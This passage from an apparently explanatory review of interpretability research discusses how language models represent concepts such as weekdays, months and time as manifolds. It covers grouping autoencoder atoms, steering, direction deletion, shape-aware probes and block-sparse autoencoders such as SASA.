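The number *h*ᵢ accounts for how often an atom is active overall. The coupling *J*ᵢⱼ measures how strongly two atoms tend to be active together, after controlling for all the others. Couplings are positive between atoms that capture a manifold, since these are active together, and negative between atoms that shatter it, since these exclude one another. Negative couplings are just as useful as positive ones for finding the group. Dilution produces a mixture of signs and is the hardest case.

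The team tested five measures of similarity on nine atoms, the three best for each of colours, days and temperature. Ising couplings and a simpler measure of how often one atom is active when another is separated the three concepts most clearly. Cosine similarity failed to separate them. The sample was small, and the team had used labels to choose it. Without labels, the method recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias, as well as an unexpected group for how uncertain a scientific measurement is. The researchers still call such grouping a workaround, because atoms that respond to several things blur the pattern.

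### Unstable dictionaries and brittle steering

Retraining an autoencoder from a different random start often gives different atoms, and steering with a single atom often works poorly. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that manifolds can explain both problems.

The geometry supports their explanation of the instability. On a continuous ring, rotating all seven atoms by the same angle leaves the mean squared error at 0.064, so two training runs can end with different atoms and equally good reconstructions. With seven separate days, the best atoms are fixed, because only atoms that point at the days give zero error with one atom active.

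The team also compared different autoencoders. The atoms' directions matched poorly between them, as did the atoms' responses to random training data, but their responses to points on a particular manifold matched well. The team's explanation predicts this, but so does accurate reconstruction, because any two autoencoders that rebuild the manifold accurately have to preserve its shape. The autoencoders also differed in design and settings, and the team did not measure how many of the unstable atoms lie on manifolds. Manifolds may therefore cause some of the instability, but their share is unknown.

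The evidence on steering is thinner. Suppose a researcher adds a Tuesday atom with strength *α* to an activation at Monday. The result is

(1 + 0.623*α*, 0.782*α*)

At *α* = 1 the activation lies halfway between the two days in angle, but 1.80 from the centre. At *α* = 3 it has turned 39 of the 51.4 degrees to Tuesday and is 3.7 from the centre. As *α* increases, the edit brings the activation closer to Tuesday's angle without reaching it, and pushes it further off the ring.

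Moving activations off the ring may do no harm, though. When Engels and colleagues placed activations at up to twice the normal radius, the angle still determined the answer. Bhalla and colleagues steered Llama between the average activations for neighbouring values and saw its outputs change smoothly. They did not steer with single atoms on the same manifolds for comparison, so their explanation of brittle steering remains a reasonable but untested hypothesis.

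### What remains after removing one direction

Researchers sometimes test whether a model needs a concept by deleting its direction. For a direction *u* of length 1, they replace the activation *h* with

*h* − (*h*·*u*)*u*

This sets the dot product with *u* to zero and leaves the components perpendicular to *u* unchanged. If *u* is the concept's only direction, this removes the concept completely.

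On a weekday ring, deleting Monday's direction removes the cosine and leaves the sine, which still has a different value for each day. If the noise has a standard deviation of a tenth of the ring's radius, choosing the day with the closest sine identifies the correct day 87% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing. The days now lie along a line, with Monday in the middle, between Thursday and Friday, so a single threshold can no longer separate it from the other days, but two neurons can.

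Deleting the direction of a probe for the day's number gives a more misleading result. The numbers 0 to 6 are symmetrical about Thursday, so the best probe direction is at right angles to Thursday's. Deleting it leaves each day's position along Thursday's own direction:

| Days | Position after deletion |
|---|---|
| Thursday | 1.00 |
| Wednesday, Friday | 0.62 |
| Tuesday, Saturday | −0.22 |
| Monday, Sunday | −0.90 |

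A new linear probe for the day's number explains none of the variance, because the two days in each pair are numbered equally far above and below Thursday. Yet 1.95 of the original 2.81 bits of information about the day remain, enough to identify Thursday and narrow the other days down to pairs. The researcher might wrongly conclude from the probe that all of this information is gone.

Deleting the whole plane removes a flat ring completely. If the ring also contains higher harmonics with strengths of ½ and ⅓, 27% of the variance among the days remains, and all seven days are still distinct.

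Dalili and Mahdavi deleted larger subspaces in Mistral 7B, using groups of atoms from an autoencoder they designed. Deleting the weekday group's subspace at layer 8 cut the total probability of weekday names from 90.0% to 45.2%, and deleting the month group's cut that of month names from 86.1% to 40.9%. Deleting random subspaces had no measurable effect. The subspaces clearly matter, but the model still often named a weekday or a month, so it must also get this information from elsewhere. Because the test measured whether the model named any weekday, it doesn't show whether the model could still identify the correct one.

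### Probes that allow for shape

A circular probe works if the researcher already suspects a circle. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, compare a circle with other candidate shapes. Each candidate is a rule for how far apart two values should be. A line puts Monday and Sunday 6 apart, for example, while a circle puts them as close together as Monday and Tuesday. The method then fits a linear map *W* that makes the distances between mapped activations match the rule, by minimising

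Σ (‖*W*(*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ)‖² − *d*(*y*ᵢ, *y*ⱼ)²)²

where *x* is an activation, *y* its label and *d* the distance under the candidate shape. On activations kept out of the fit, the remaining mismatch, called stress, shows how well the shape holds.

Tiblias and colleagues tested seven possible shapes for representations of time, including lines, logarithmic lines, semicircles, circles and clusters, mainly in three small open models. Their prompts described three people doing something at different times and asked, for example, who did it first. Calendar dates formed a clear circle, while other kinds of time fitted lines or clusters better. The best shape also changed when the same text ended with a different question. Adding noise to the subspaces they identified made the models' answers worse, while the same amount of noise in random subspaces had almost no effect.

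Stress scores for different shapes are often close, so the team repeated the fits on many splits of the data and accepted the best-fitting shape only if statistical tests distinguished it from every other candidate. These tests cannot solve a more basic problem with short cycles. If each weekday has its own direction, one linear map sends the seven days exactly onto a circle and another sends them exactly onto a line, so both shapes have zero stress although neither describes the arrangement. Leaving whole days out of the fit, as Berdnikov and Liokumovich did with stars, would help because a map fitted to six unrelated directions cannot predict where the seventh belongs.

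Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, removes the need to list shapes in advance. An ordinary probe predicts a fixed target, such as the year. The Manifold Probe also learns the target. It searches for a function *f* of the concept and a weighted sum of the activation that agree as closely as possible, so it minimises

Σ (*f*(*yᵢ*) − *w*·*xᵢ* − *b*)²

plus penalties for large weights and for functions that wiggle too much. It requires *f* to have a mean of zero and a variance of one, since otherwise *f* = 0 would be a perfect answer. Then it looks for a second function uncorrelated with the first, and so on. A further regression finds the direction that goes with each function, and together these trace out the manifold.

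On a noiseless weekday ring without higher harmonics, the probe would find the cosine and sine and no other predictable functions. If the ring had higher harmonics, the probe would find those too, whereas a circular probe ignores them. Modell tested the probe on Llama 2 7B using the release dates of 29,503 songs, films and books and the locations of 17,381 places in the United States, but did not test it on weekdays. The most predictable function of time was close to the year. Combinations of the first five functions of time picked out individual decades, and combinations of 32 functions of location picked out many of the states.

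Modell also steered the model along the curve for time, which made it more likely to complete a sentence with the intended release year. Success varied considerably with the target year and the layer, and dropped sharply after layer 15. The method needs tens of thousands of examples for large models, unless the researcher first reduces the number of dimensions. It also assumes that the concept is independent of everything else in the text, which is rarely entirely true.

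### Autoencoders with planes as atoms

Another remedy is to make the autoencoder's unit a small subspace. The autoencoder groups its atoms into blocks of, for example, six, keeps the few blocks with the largest norms, and sets the rest to zero. Strengths within an active block can take any value, including negative ones. A block with two perpendicular directions can therefore represent a flat ring exactly, with strengths cos *θ* and sin *θ*, and no third direction is needed. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) says that a whole colour circle can switch on as one atom.

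*Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) tested three versions on artificial sums of manifolds. A single block explained 93 to 97% of the variance of the manifold it matched, compared with about 53% for an ordinary autoencoder. The data followed the formula the design assumes, so the result shows that the method works when its assumption is true.

Fel and colleagues studied real activations from image models, where the blocks typically used two to four dimensions. In InceptionV1, they found that all the known curve detectors read from one continuous manifold, including higher harmonics. Evidence from individual neurons had only suggested such a loop.

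Dalili and Mahdavi built a similar autoencoder for language models, called SASA, with an extra penalty that shrinks unneeded dimensions in each block. In Mistral 7B, the average activations for the twelve months formed a complete ring in calendar order inside one block. For GPT-2 small, they compared SASA with three ordinary designs that had the same number of atoms and the same training data. The table gives the best result among those three designs on each measure.

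| | Best ordinary autoencoder | SASA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2's performance kept when the reconstruction replaces its activations | 99.7% | 98.7% |
| Share of a concept family that falls to atoms other than its main ones | 46.4% | 23.9% |
| Accuracy in telling which member of a family is present | 68.9% | 86.2% |
| Accuracy in predicting, from a written description, when a unit is active | 88.4% | 83.2% |

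The families were sets such as weekdays, months, colours and countries. SASA keeps each family together better and makes it easier to identify the member, but it loses about four times as much of GPT-2's performance. Its blocks are also harder to describe in words, perhaps because each covers several related values.

The result for family members makes SASA look somewhat better than it is, because the test allowed either one block of six directions or up to six ordinary atoms. An autoencoder with a perfect atom for every month would fail this test, since it would need at least eleven of those atoms to tell the twelve months apart.

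The researcher also has to choose the size of the blocks. When Dalili and Mahdavi reduced it from six directions to two, the share of a family represented by other atoms rose from 23.9% to 43.4%, almost as high as in the best ordinary autoencoder. Two directions are enough for a flat ring, but most families seem to need more. Large blocks, however, can mix concepts. One block in GPT-2 responded to days, months, years and seasons, each in its own region of the block's six dimensions, so a researcher who sees that the block is active must still check which region the activation falls in to tell which of the four is present.
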